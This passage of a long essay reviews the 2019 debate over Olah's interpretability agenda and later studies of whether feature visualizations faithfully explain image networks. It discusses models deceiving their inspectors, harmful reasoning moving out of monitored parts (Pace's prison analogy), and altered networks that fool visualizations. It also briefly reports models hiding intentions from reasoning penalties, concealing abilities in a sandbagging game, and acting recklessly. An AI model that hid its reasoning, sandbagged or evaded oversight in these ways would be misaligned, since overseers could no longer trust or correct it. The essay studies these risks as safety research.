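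Shah was more hopeful. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, he guessed that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they became more powerful. A network trained on a narrow task can rely on features that work for that task but are useless elsewhere. His example was an image classifier with a detector for "lemon tennis balls". A system that has to predict many different things would need features that are useful almost everywhere, such as three-dimensional space, causes, agents and deception, and people use those too. Shah imagined applying Olah's technique to a neuron in such a system and finding that it fires when one person in a dialogue is trying to deceive the other. If this is right, narrow image classifiers may in one respect be harder to interpret than more powerful systems.

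Olah had a similar theory, based on his impression that InceptionV1 had clearer concepts than the older and weaker AlexNet. He thought weak models lacked the capacity to express the concepts they needed and used confused ones instead. He expected concepts to become clearer up to roughly human-level performance, and then to stay crisp but become increasingly alien. Rohin Shah summarized his own interview in his alignment research newsletter about five months later. He called the two theories very similar and said he had not known Olah's views at the time of the interview. The agreement is only modest evidence, because Shah had introduced the idea as "a lot sketchier" than his first reason for optimism and already knew Olah's visualizations.

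### Familiar concepts that are hard to find

Filan thought the main argument against this research had always been that people might not manage to understand powerful systems. He noted that the 2019 post mostly described the benefits of success. Its only argument that success was possible was Olah's claim that concepts become increasingly clear, and Filan found the evidence for that claim weak. He wrote that classifiers seem to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is hard to reason confidently about those concepts without knowing how the network constructs them. He also pointed out that feature visualization produces bizarre images when the search has few enough constraints, which suggested to him that people did not really understand what the neurons represented.

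More generally, he argued that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover. People understand one another's concepts well, yet neuroscientists struggle to work out the details of those concepts from a brain's wiring and chemistry. An AI system could likewise have an ordinary concept of a bribe, spread across its weights in a form that nobody could recognize.

The comparison with brains probably makes networks seem harder to understand than they are. Researchers can inspect every weight in a network, rerun it on any input, and switch off a single neuron to see what changes. Olah's pitch to neuroscientists was that experiments would be much easier than on brains. But Filan's distinction still undermines the inference that we will be able to read stronger models because they will share our concepts.

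In the long term, Olah hoped for something like compilation in reverse. A compiler turns human-written code into machine instructions, and he wanted to turn a network back into code that people could understand. He expected the result to be enormous, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, but faithful to the model. He argued that networks seem to learn meaningful features, so with enough effort people could inspect every neuron.

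Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what "faithful" could mean, since the numbers in a neural network vary continuously and ordinary code works in discrete steps. He suggested trying the idea on a toy network of 100 neurons. Gabriel Goh, who worked on the Clarity team, replied that people can understand numerical algorithms too. Under his working definition, a faithful version could replace the original network without changing its final accuracy. Researchers could round weights or delete ones that made no difference, but they were not trying to build a simpler approximation. He said the team was already making progress on a fairly sophisticated vision model.

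Researchers can test Goh's definition, but it is too weak for safety. Suppose a network has a hidden rule that changes its answer for one photograph in a million. On a test set of 50,000 photographs, a readable replacement without the rule would almost certainly have the same accuracy as the original. The replacement would then meet the definition even though it lacked the rule, which is what an auditor would most need to find.

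Another concern was the amount of labour involved. By the time Filan wrote his review, Olah's team had published detailed findings about the insides of networks, but they had inspected weights and neurons by hand, and Filan did not expect that to scale. At ten minutes per neuron, inspecting a network with 10,000 neurons would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. A network with ten million neurons would take more than 800 working years, not counting the connections between them.

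Hubinger proposed that AI systems help the human overseer. He thought Olah's prediction that interpretability would fall beyond human level assumed an unaided human, and that with a stronger overseer interpretability might level off or even keep rising. This addresses both the labour and the alien concepts. But people would then have to trust the AI systems that explain the model to them, and they wanted interpretability partly to establish whether such trust was justified. Filan concluded that the research was promising, but that the public evidence could not convince a reader of the post of this unless the reader also deferred to the optimists who did the work.

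### What early success and failure prove

Pace noticed that researchers drew opposite conclusions from their own experience. Olah had made steady progress and saw no principled reason for it to stop before full understanding. By Pace's reading, Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had made little progress in trying to make machine-learning systems understandable, and saw no principled reason to expect that she would ever fully succeed. Pace also quoted Christiano's view that failing at a problem a few times is little evidence of how hard it is, because people often fail at first and then solve the problem after ten years of effort.

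Olah agreed with this description of his optimism and was not surprised that others had made less progress. His first three years or so included many false starts, such as visualizing very small networks. After DeepDream, he needed about two more years to work out how to use it as a scientific tool, even with excellent collaborators and supportive employers. If he had given up after three years, his experience would have looked much like Taylor's, so her difficulties are weak evidence that the problem is hopeless.

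Olah's persistence is also only weak evidence that the problem is solvable. He wrote that he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism" and found the partial answers beautiful. Someone with that motive would continue whether or not full understanding was possible.

Christiano's ten-year rule may not apply to understanding a network either. In Shah's summary, the rule is that researchers usually either solve a "clean" algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible. Shah objected that AI risk is messier, because nobody can state the problem formally without relying on intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something". The problem of understanding a network also relies on such ideas. Goh tried to define a formal standard, but a replacement could meet it and still baffle its reader.

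### Models that deceive their inspectors

Hubinger's case for auditing did not cover models that actively try to deceive the tools. A critic can reply that these models matter most, so audits might miss the main danger even if they caught nearly everything else. Shah told AI Impacts that he could not really imagine AI causing human extinction without deception, and he believed most people who worried about the risk agreed. He later mentioned one possible exception, in which people gradually hand the economy over to AI systems.

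Auditing could even make developers slightly more likely to deploy a deceptive model. Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 60 produce a good model, 30 produce one with an ordinary flaw and 10 produce a deceptive one. An audit that catches every ordinary flaw but no deception passes 70 models, of which 10 are deceptive. If the developers keep retraining until a model passes, their chance of deploying a bad model of either kind falls from 40% to 14%. But their chance of deploying a deceptive one rises from 10% to 14%, because the audit rejects the models with ordinary flaws and none of the deceptive ones.

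Fixing the flaws that interpretability tools find can cause problems even if the model is not deceptive. Shah explained why in a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*. Developers who inspect a system and fix what they find enough times are in effect training it to have only failures that their tools cannot detect, so a clean inspection after many repairs is less reassuring than a clean first inspection. Shah said he would be pretty pessimistic about a system in which interpretability had found 10 or 20 different errors, even after its developers had fixed them. If a tool detects about half of all flaws, 20 discoveries suggest that about 20 more remain.

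Shah's argument applies to any repair guided by inspecting a model, and later evidence supports it. When OpenAI penalized bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, the model learned to hide them. In the 2025 sandbagging game, which the auditors lost, some models were concealing their abilities, so it is closer to the case Hubinger exempted.

One response, which Hubinger suggested, is to use model diffing to follow how a model changes during training, instead of examining only the finished model. *Transparency and AGI safety*, a later post that strongly favours this research, makes the same point with the example of an AI that runs a paperclip factory. If its developers saw that it had begun to learn about biological weapons, they could discard it before it became competent. The tools would then only have to recognize an unskilled deceiver, which is much easier than recognizing a skilled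 one, provided that deception develops gradually and leaves signs that people can read at an early stage. The post concedes that this would be a complete solution only with exact transparency, which researchers were "nowhere near" having.

The post argues for pursuing the research anyway because the alternatives look worse. Developers can search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train on those, but they cannot guarantee finding every failure. They can try to prove that a model behaves well on all inputs, but that requires describing every input it could encounter, which seems very hard for a system that acts in the world. The post acknowledges that this argument rests on not having thought of a better approach, rather than on a proof that none exists. The argument is a good reason to work on transparency, but it does little to show that the work will succeed.

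Shah also doubted that deception would come as a complete surprise. He expected weaker systems to deceive people without causing a catastrophe, and he expected people to investigate when they found that a system had hidden information. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, asked about the worry that people would not notice every way a system was bad. Shah took this to mean that they might mistake deception for an ordinary error. He thought that was unlikely, but allowed that they might not be able to tell whether the system had hidden the information on purpose. Even if interpretability didn't catch every deceiver, it might help people understand an incident they had already noticed. Anthropic used it in this more limited way in 2026, when it found that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive.

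### Office blocks 17 and 18

Shah's general case for understanding AI was that people build useful things by deliberately combining parts they understand. Pace replied in a November 2019 post, *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, that this is not enough when something much more powerful is looking for weaknesses. In most engineering, he argued, a bad design breaks or does something stupid, but an AI system that is slightly wrong might pursue the wrong goal very competently. He compared it to a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers, and waits until it can collapse all at once.

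He used the analogy of a prison to explain why a little more transparency might not help. The staff send prisoners to work in various office blocks without watching them. The staff then start watching block 17, where they reward good work and punish plotting. The work in block 17 improves, and the prisoners dig their tunnel in block 18.

Suppose the prison has 20 office blocks. If prisoners choose where to dig at random, watching 19 blocks catches 95% of tunnels. If they know which blocks the staff watch, watching 19 catches none, and the prison is secure only if the staff watch all 20. Watching each additional block still makes the prisoners more useful. In the same way, Pace thought, people might understand more and more of a network and get better work from it, while harmful reasoning moved to the parts they did not yet understand. Being able to read all the weights does not prevent this,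 because the level at which people understand them is what matters.

Pace called himself a layman in machine learning and wrote that the research under discussion mostly seemed very helpful to him. In the comments on Hubinger's post, he asked the Clarity team to explain how dangerous optimization gets into a system, and what would let people find it in a transparent system and remove it.

In the comments on Pace's post, Shah answered that the aim should be to have no prisoners, meaning that people could try to avoid creating a powerful adversary in the first place. They might do this by solving alignment for small increases in intelligence and letting each generation of AI help design the next. Researchers would then use the tools to look for the first signs of an adversary, while nothing was yet working against them. In the prison analogy, watching 19 blocks would again be worth 95%. Shah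 acknowledged that the tools would still have to be extremely reliable, because a single random failure could turn into an adversary that is hard to correct.

Another commenter replied on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher and one of the best-known pessimists about AI. Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid creating an adversary, but he thought that doing so was most of the problem and that a good safety plan should not assume it was easy. Shah agreed that a plan without that assumption would be better, all else being equal, but he expected it to take a lot more time and effort, which people might not have. Both sides therefore accepted that transparency could not hold back a powerful adversary indefinitely, but they disagreed about how likely people were to face one.

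Pace's example counts most against process feedback, because his prisoners move the tunnel after the staff start punishing what they see. If an audit's results are never used in training, there is much less pressure for harmful reasoning to move out of view.

### If capabilities jump

Shah's answer to Pace assumed that AI would improve gradually, and he said his beliefs would change radically if he expected a sudden jump. Much of the 2019 case rests on the same assumption. Olah expected interpretability to work on models up to human level and perhaps a little beyond. If progress is gradual, people would have years to work with models in that range and use them to prepare for stronger ones. If progress came in a jump, developers might go straight from models they can interpret to models with alien concepts. They would have no milder cases of deception to learn from, and researchers would have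 no time to adopt better design habits.

Raemon, who had suggested that partial understanding might be more dangerous than none, had no firm view on whether gradual progress or a jump was more likely. Over the previous year, he had come to find gradual progress somewhat more plausible. Nobody in the discussion suggested how interpretability could help much if progress came in a jump.

In his newsletter, Shah guessed a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. If AI improved discontinuously, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though he was far less sure of that figure. He wrote that several of his reasons for optimism, including the one about interpretability, were "quite weak" in that case. Taken literally, the two estimates imply that he gave a discontinuous jump a probability of at most one in seven,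 since $0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{7}$ equals the whole 10% risk. Someone who accepted the 70% figure but thought a jump as likely as not would estimate an overall risk of at least 35%.

Shah now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he still maintained that there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems would end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. But he also said that developers have to make one set of weights satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, and that a change meant to improve one of them, such as safety, affects others in ways nobody anticipated. His description suggests that the developers of the most advanced models still lack the kind of understanding he recommended in 2019.

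## Do the pictures show what the network computes?

Olah and his critics disagreed mostly about future systems, but researchers can already test one of the disputed points, whether the pictures explain a network faithfully. A faithful explanation matches what the network computes, rather than only looking plausible. A curious researcher who misreads a picture of a neuron may lose only a few hours, but an auditor who misreads one may approve a dangerous model. An overseer who rewards a model for reasons she wrongly thinks are good may make the model worse.

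### Cats, foxes and cars

Unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and foxes, and also to car bodies. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert showed this in *Feature Visualization* (2017) by using the diversity term to make several pictures of the unit. Another unit responded to many kinds of balls, which fit under one idea, but no single idea covers both a fox and a car. They wrote that such cases suggested neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. The following year, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* called these neurons "poly-semantic", which researchers now write as "polysemantic".

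In his 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. His open questions included how common polysemantic neurons are, why they form, and whether they can be detected without a person inspecting each neuron.

Polysemantic neurons matter for safety because a label that fits one meaning hides the others. Suppose an auditor examines a camera system that decides whom to let through a gate. The photographs that most excite one neuron all show staff badges, so she labels it "badge" and is satisfied that it counts towards opening the gate. If the neuron also responds to yellow parcels, the gate may open for anyone carrying one, and her notes give nobody a reason to check. (The baseball that made InceptionV1 mistake a whale for a shark worked in much the same way.)

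### Are neurons better than random directions?

If neurons are the wrong units, combinations of them might be the right ones. A layer with 256 neurons has a 256-dimensional activation space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and every weighted combination of neurons is another direction. The axes might be no more significant than the other directions.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this by choosing a direction $v$ and finding the images with the highest value of

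$$\phi(x)\cdot v$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations for image $x$. When $v$ was a single neuron, the top images had something in common, such as a rounded stroke in a handwritten digit. When $v$ was random, they seemed to have just as much in common. One random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that most of the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual neurons, but they had judged the similarity by eye.

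Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a measurement. They used a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts. The labels for objects, such as lamps, pick out individual pixels, while those for scenes and textures apply to whole images. For each channel, they took the regions $M$ where it fired in its top 0.5%, and compared them with the regions $L$ that carried the label for a concept:

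$$\text{score} = \frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}$$

A channel with a score above 0.04 counted as a detector for the concept. The researchers then applied a random rotation to one AlexNet layer, replacing its 256 channels with 256 random combinations of them. The next layer can undo the rotation, so no information is lost and the network gives exactly the same answers. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also found a significant drop in AlexNets trained on two other sets of photographs.

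In Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. This fits both results, since the few images that activate a direction most strongly may share a theme even if the direction as a whole responds to unrelated things.

The 80% drop is good evidence that neurons are a better place to start than random directions, but not that each neuron has one meaning. The threshold for a match was generous. If a channel highlights 100 pixels and the concept covers 100, they only need to share eight. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. And when a channel matched several concepts, Bau and colleagues counted only the one with the highest score.

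### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but any number of directions fit if they can overlap.

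Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and the network must recognize cats, balls and cars. The layer can represent a cat by activating A, a ball by activating B, and a car by activating both. The next layer can then recover all three features by computing A − B for cats, B − A for balls and A + B − 1 for cars, and replacing negative results with zero, as most neurons do.

| In the photograph | A | B | Cat (A − B) | Ball (B − A) | Car (A + B − 1) |
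|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and ball | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme works without error as long as only one of these things appears at a time. It fails on a picture of a cat with a ball, which the network misclassifies as a car. If each feature appears independently in 1% of photographs, a cat and a ball appear together in only one photograph in 10,000, so the network gains a third feature and rarely makes this mistake. The scheme depends on the step that turns negative numbers into zeros. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that in a purely linear network, overlapping features would interfere with one another and make the network worse at its task.

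A neuron that fires for both cats and cars is polysemantic. Feature visualization might produce a picture of either, depending on the random noise it starts from. Someone who sees a cat and switches off the neuron to stop the network recognizing cats will also stop it recognizing cars.

Features in real networks could be more thoroughly hidden. Olah asked in his slides whether there are features nobody sees because they are always small parts of many neurons. If "car" added slightly to the activations of 50 neurons, each of which responded much more strongly to something else, a person could look at all 50 pictures without seeing a car.

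The amount of superposition may depend partly on how developers train a network. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes toy models with 1,000 possible features and far fewer dimensions. More frequent features tended to be better represented, and changing the weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, changed the degree of superposition. These results are only weak evidence about large networks.

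### What sparse autoencoders do

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the overlapping features. It takes a layer's activations $h$, computes a longer list of numbers $f$, and then tries to reconstruct $h$ from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh+b),\qquad \hat h = Df$$

ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to minimize

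$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes large values in $f$, so most entries of $f$ are zero for any given image.

For the two neurons above, a sparse autoencoder with three units could learn the last three columns of the table. When A and B are both 1, it could represent this as a cat plus a ball or as a car. If the three feature directions all have length 1, the cat and the ball need a value of 1 each, for a total of 2, while the car alone needs about 1.4, so the sparsity penalty favours the car. This is usually right, because cars are much more common than kittens with balls, but the autoencoder makes the same mistake about the kitten as the network does.

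An auditor can now label three units that each have one meaning, which is a real improvement. But she still has to work out what each unit means, usually from the inputs that activate it most, and she can get this wrong, as happened with the badge. The reconstruction is also rarely perfect, and it could leave out something she needed to find.

### A heatmap for a network that has learned nothing

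Warnings about unfaithful explanations first concerned saliency maps, the heatmaps of important pixels that Olah and his colleagues also criticized in 2018. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues built two networks that gave the same answer for every handwritten digit. The second network differed from the first only in using −1 and 0 for black and white pixels instead of 0 and 1, and in having first-layer constants that compensated for the shift.

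Several methods produced different maps for the two networks. One was gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Suppose the gradient is 2 for both a white pixel in the digit and a black pixel in the background. Their scores are 2 and 0 in the first network, but 0 and −2 in the second. The evidence seems to have moved from the digit to the background, although the decision is the same. Raw gradients produced the same map for both networks. Kindermans and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately choose a shift that produces a misleading map.

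*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used a similar formula, activation times gradient, but applied it to hidden layers. A zero in a hidden layer means that the detector did not fire, whereas a zero in a pixel is only a convention for storing black. This particular criticism therefore has less force against the 2018 interfaces than against maps of pixels.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A method that explains the network should then give a very different map. Raw gradients did, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients, barely changed. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a photograph without using a network.

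After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of a network, gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, no longer matched the original. Someone looking only at the outline would have missed the change. In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize, and some of the maps still looked reasonable. They warned against relying on visual inspection alone, and the warning applies equally to pictures of neurons.

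Guided Backpropagation had passed the 2017 test, so passing one test does not make a method faithful. A method that fails a test may still be faithful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the randomization test's results depend on the task. Both raw gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Researchers still use the test, for example to check the maps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

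### Photographs did better

A comparable test of feature visualization came later. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a network will do. They showed ten people nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it very little. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate the channel, so guessing would succeed half the time.

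With pictures made by the 2017 method, people were right 82% of the time. With ordinary photographs, included as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time, more confident, and almost four seconds faster. If people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% and 84% of the trials, respectively. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with the made pictures and 91% with the photographs, and those familiar with such networks did no better than the others.

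In the same study, people did only slightly better with channels chosen for their clarity than with random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result counts against critics' suspicion that researchers published only their clearest pictures.

One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, because the participants were judging photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want explanations of how networks handle natural images. That is a good reply for most purposes, but the main argument for optimized pictures in 2017 was that they separate what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies it, and this study could not test that. For example, if a channel responds to lawn mowers and the photographs that activate it most all show mowers on grass, a participant who thinks it responds to grass will still usually choose the right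 photograph.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different part. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. People had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. For example, if a channel responds to a mower but not to grass, someone who understands this should choose the copy in which the mower is visible.

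The 323 participants, recruited online, worked in groups that saw different kinds of example.

| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimized pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, or other combinations and variants | 66–67% |

Optimized pictures helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Showing both together, as Olah and his colleagues recommended, did not help more either. Someone who saw no examples and always chose the copy in which the main object was visible would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the participants.

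Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that patches of a fixed size and shape are a crude way to remove a cause, since a patch over the mower also hides some grass. Accuracy also varied greatly between channels, and was high for one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. Optimized pictures may therefore still isolate a cause in some cases, but the study shows that people could not count on them to do so for channels chosen at random. Such channels are closer to what an auditor would face than a few well-chosen examples are.

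### The Mona Lisa in the network

These studies used unaltered networks. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered networks so that feature visualization would show whatever they chose. They added a small component to InceptionV1 that could tell photographs from optimized images, and made the altered units respond differently to each. A unit that recognized feathers in photographs could then produce a picture of a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. When they altered every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different technique, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy.

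Geirhos and colleagues gave the example of a start-up that wants to hide something from a regulator. They did not know whether this would ever happen, and they assumed that the regulator uses a fixed method and cannot change its settings. Still, they concluded that feature visualization is not a reliable way to audit a model that someone else trained.

They also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If an optimized picture of "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. Let $s_p$ be the similarity between the activations for the picture and for photographs of the same class, $s_c$ the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and $s_d$ the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score is

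$$\frac{s_p-s_d}{s_c-s_d}$$

A score of 1 means the network processes the picture much like another cat photograph, and 0 means it processes the picture no more like a cat photograph than it does a photograph of an aeroplane. The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. They tested pictures of whole classes, while most of the Distill work used pictures of channels inside the network. The participants in 2020 were right 82% of the time with pictures like these, so the pictures must convey something about how networks respond to photographs. But the low scores in the middle layers, where the network detects parts of objects, are hard to dismiss as a difference in colour or texture.

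Their last argument is mathematical. Suppose two neurons have activations between 0 and 1, and both fire most for the same picture of a dog and least for the same grey square. One fires at 0.9 for every other animal, and the other at 0.1. The two neurons' pictures are identical, so they don't show how either neuron responds to a cat. Guessing 0.5 for every image is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting activations from the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error.

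The proof rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that pictures of typical neurons mislead people. It also concerns only the images that activate a neuron most and least. Generating many images instead of searching for the best one, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues proposed in 2026, would provide more information. Images close enough to photographs might get past a component like the one in the altered networks, but this would need testing. *VITAL*, the 2025 method whose pictures people found easier to interpret, is a weaker answer, because a picture can be easy to interpret and still be wrong.

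Geirhos and colleagues recommended using feature visualization to explore a network and other methods to confirm what the pictures suggest. The essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems reached a similar conclusion. It compared the pictures to exploratory analysis in psychology, where a test of a hypothesis counts only if researchers decide in advance how they will do it.

Olah's team had already begun to check its interpretations of neurons in other ways. According to his slides, removing a detector for heads and necks facing right made InceptionV1 misclassify animals that faced right. The team also wrote a small program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers by hand, building up to curve detectors. Such tests are much stronger evidence than a clear picture, because they would probably fail if the team had misunderstood the neurons. But they are slow, and these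 two covered only a part of the network that the team already understood.

### How good does a detector have to be?

The 2018 reply to such doubts was that features "do not need to be flawless detectors" to be useful. For example, a feature that sometimes responds to a folded napkin can still mostly detect floppy ears.

This reply covers detectors that make mistakes, but much of the later evidence concerns whether people are right about what a neuron detects. If the "floppy-ear" neuron really responds to brown fur, it may be working perfectly, but anyone who relies on its label will draw false conclusions.

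The reply still holds up well for finding flaws. The activation atlas researchers could misread many pictures and lose only a little time, because they tested their ideas on photographs and discarded those that failed. They found the noodle and baseball examples this way.

Feature visualization is weak support for declaring a model safe. Suppose each interpretation of a neuron has a 90% chance of being right, and an auditor's conclusion depends on 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. She can improve the odds by testing each interpretation, for instance by switching the neuron off. But these tests only check the meanings she has thought of and would not lead her to ones she hasn't considered.

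The reply fails when someone has a reason to mislead the auditor. Ordinary errors are scattered across the network, and some will be harmless. A developer with something to hide can put the error exactly where the auditor will look, and process feedback could do the same by accident.

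## Did understanding carry over to stronger models?

Most of the tests of faithfulness used InceptionV1, a network from 2014 with fewer than seven million parameters. Even understanding it perfectly would do little for safety unless people could also understand much stronger models. Olah expected networks to become easier to understand as they approached human level, and he thought people could eventually rewrite a whole network as readable code.

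### A curve with a dip in it

*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes a graph Olah liked to use, which plots how easy a model is to understand against how strong it is. The simplest models are easy to understand. A linear regression, for example, might predict a house's price as $50,000 plus $2,000 per square metre. The curve then drops for small neural networks, rises again as networks get stronger, and peaks near human level. Beyond that it falls, because the models' concepts, though still crisp, are no longer ones that people have.

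Olah attributed the dip to a lack of capacity. For example, a small network with room for only one detector for dogs' ears and folded napkins might learn a muddled concept that partly fits both, whereas a larger network can learn two clear ones. He expected the final decline to be gradual. In the comments on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, he wrote that the new concepts would be "extremely useful if you can internalize them" but would take more and more effort to understand.

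His evidence for the rise was that InceptionV1 seemed clearer than AlexNet. He made this single comparison by eye, and the two networks differ in design as well as strength. The curve can still be tested, because it predicts that people will get better at telling what each part of a network responds to as networks get stronger but stay below human level. A flat or falling trend would count against it.

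Researchers can test whether models become harder to understand once they outperform people, because some already do. AlphaZero had many familiar chess concepts and a few new ones that grandmasters could partly learn, which fits a gradual decline in understanding. But the researchers who found the new concepts had kept only those they could teach to another network, so the result does not show how far the rest were from human concepts.

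### Nine vision models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) came closest to testing the rising part. It compared nine image networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images from the web. One was trained to resist adversarial examples.

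The task came from the 2020 study of feature visualization. People used example images to choose which of two new photographs would activate a unit more. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate networks were no easier to understand. With optimized pictures, they were, if anything, harder to understand.

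The pictures may have put newer networks at a disadvantage, because researchers had developed the method for making them mainly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the method's main settings for each network, but they found no generally accepted way to make such pictures for vision transformers and left those models out of that comparison. The results with photographs avoid this problem.

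They also made the task harder for two of the networks by using photographs at the 99th percentile of a unit's activation instead of those that activated it most. In a set of a million photographs, about 10,000 would activate the unit more strongly than these. Accuracy fell sharply when people had photographs as examples, and almost to chance when they had optimized pictures. People had learned what a unit does at its most extreme but little about its ordinary behaviour, which an auditor would mostly encounter.

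These results are evidence against the simplest version of the curve, in which the units of better networks become clearer, but they do not settle the matter. The nine networks did not include AlexNet, so the study did not repeat Olah's own comparison. It also looked at units one at a time, and a stronger network could have clearer concepts that are spread over many units, as the theory of superposition allows. Another possible defence is that the newest classifiers have passed human level at labelling photographs and are already on the part of the curve where clarity falls. But the 2019 post does not say whether human level means skill at one task or general ability, and anyone who could choose the meaning after seeing the results could explain away almost any of them.

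A few details are more favourable to Olah's view. In the two networks trained to match web images with text, later layers were clearer than early ones. The network trained to resist adversarial examples produced much more useful optimized images than the same architecture trained normally. Size made no such difference, so how developers train a network may matter more than its size.

### A program as long as Linux

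Olah also made the stronger claim that people could turn a network back into readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, that describes what the network really does. He contrasted this with most interpretability research, which tried to approximate a network's behaviour in particular cases.

Wei Dai asked what "faithful" could mean here, and Gabriel Goh's working definition was a readable version that could replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. He did not require identical outputs, which are nearly impossible even in principle because computers round decimals in slightly different ways. On whether people could read such code, he pointed to SIFT, a hand-written algorithm for finding matching points in photographs, which engineers understand even though it is entirely numerical.

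Dai also questioned what people would do with the code. If they read it, gave the model feedback on its reasoning, trained it and read the code again, they would in effect be writing a program through repeated feedback, which he thought seemed very inefficient.

Goh's definition is too weak for safety, but it is a useful minimum standard for the work that followed, because a method that loses accuracy does not meet it.

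### Circuits in image networks

From 2020, Olah's team and its collaborators published the Circuits thread, a series of Distill articles in which they tried to interpret a neural network. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah described the work in terms of features, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and the weights that connect them. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them.

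One circuit recognizes dogs facing either way by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combining the results, much as a programmer might write "if facing left or facing right". The team found this arrangement in many image networks, and Olah said that every vision model they had looked at contained curve detectors. If this holds widely, understanding one network makes the next easier to understand.

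This supports the readable-code claim, but only for parts of a network. The hand-written curve detectors came close to what Goh had in mind, since they replaced learned weights with ones people had worked out. Nobody did the same for all of InceptionV1. The circuits also provide little evidence about the curve relating a network's strength to the clarity of its concepts, because they show only that several networks share the same simple detectors.

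### Features of language models

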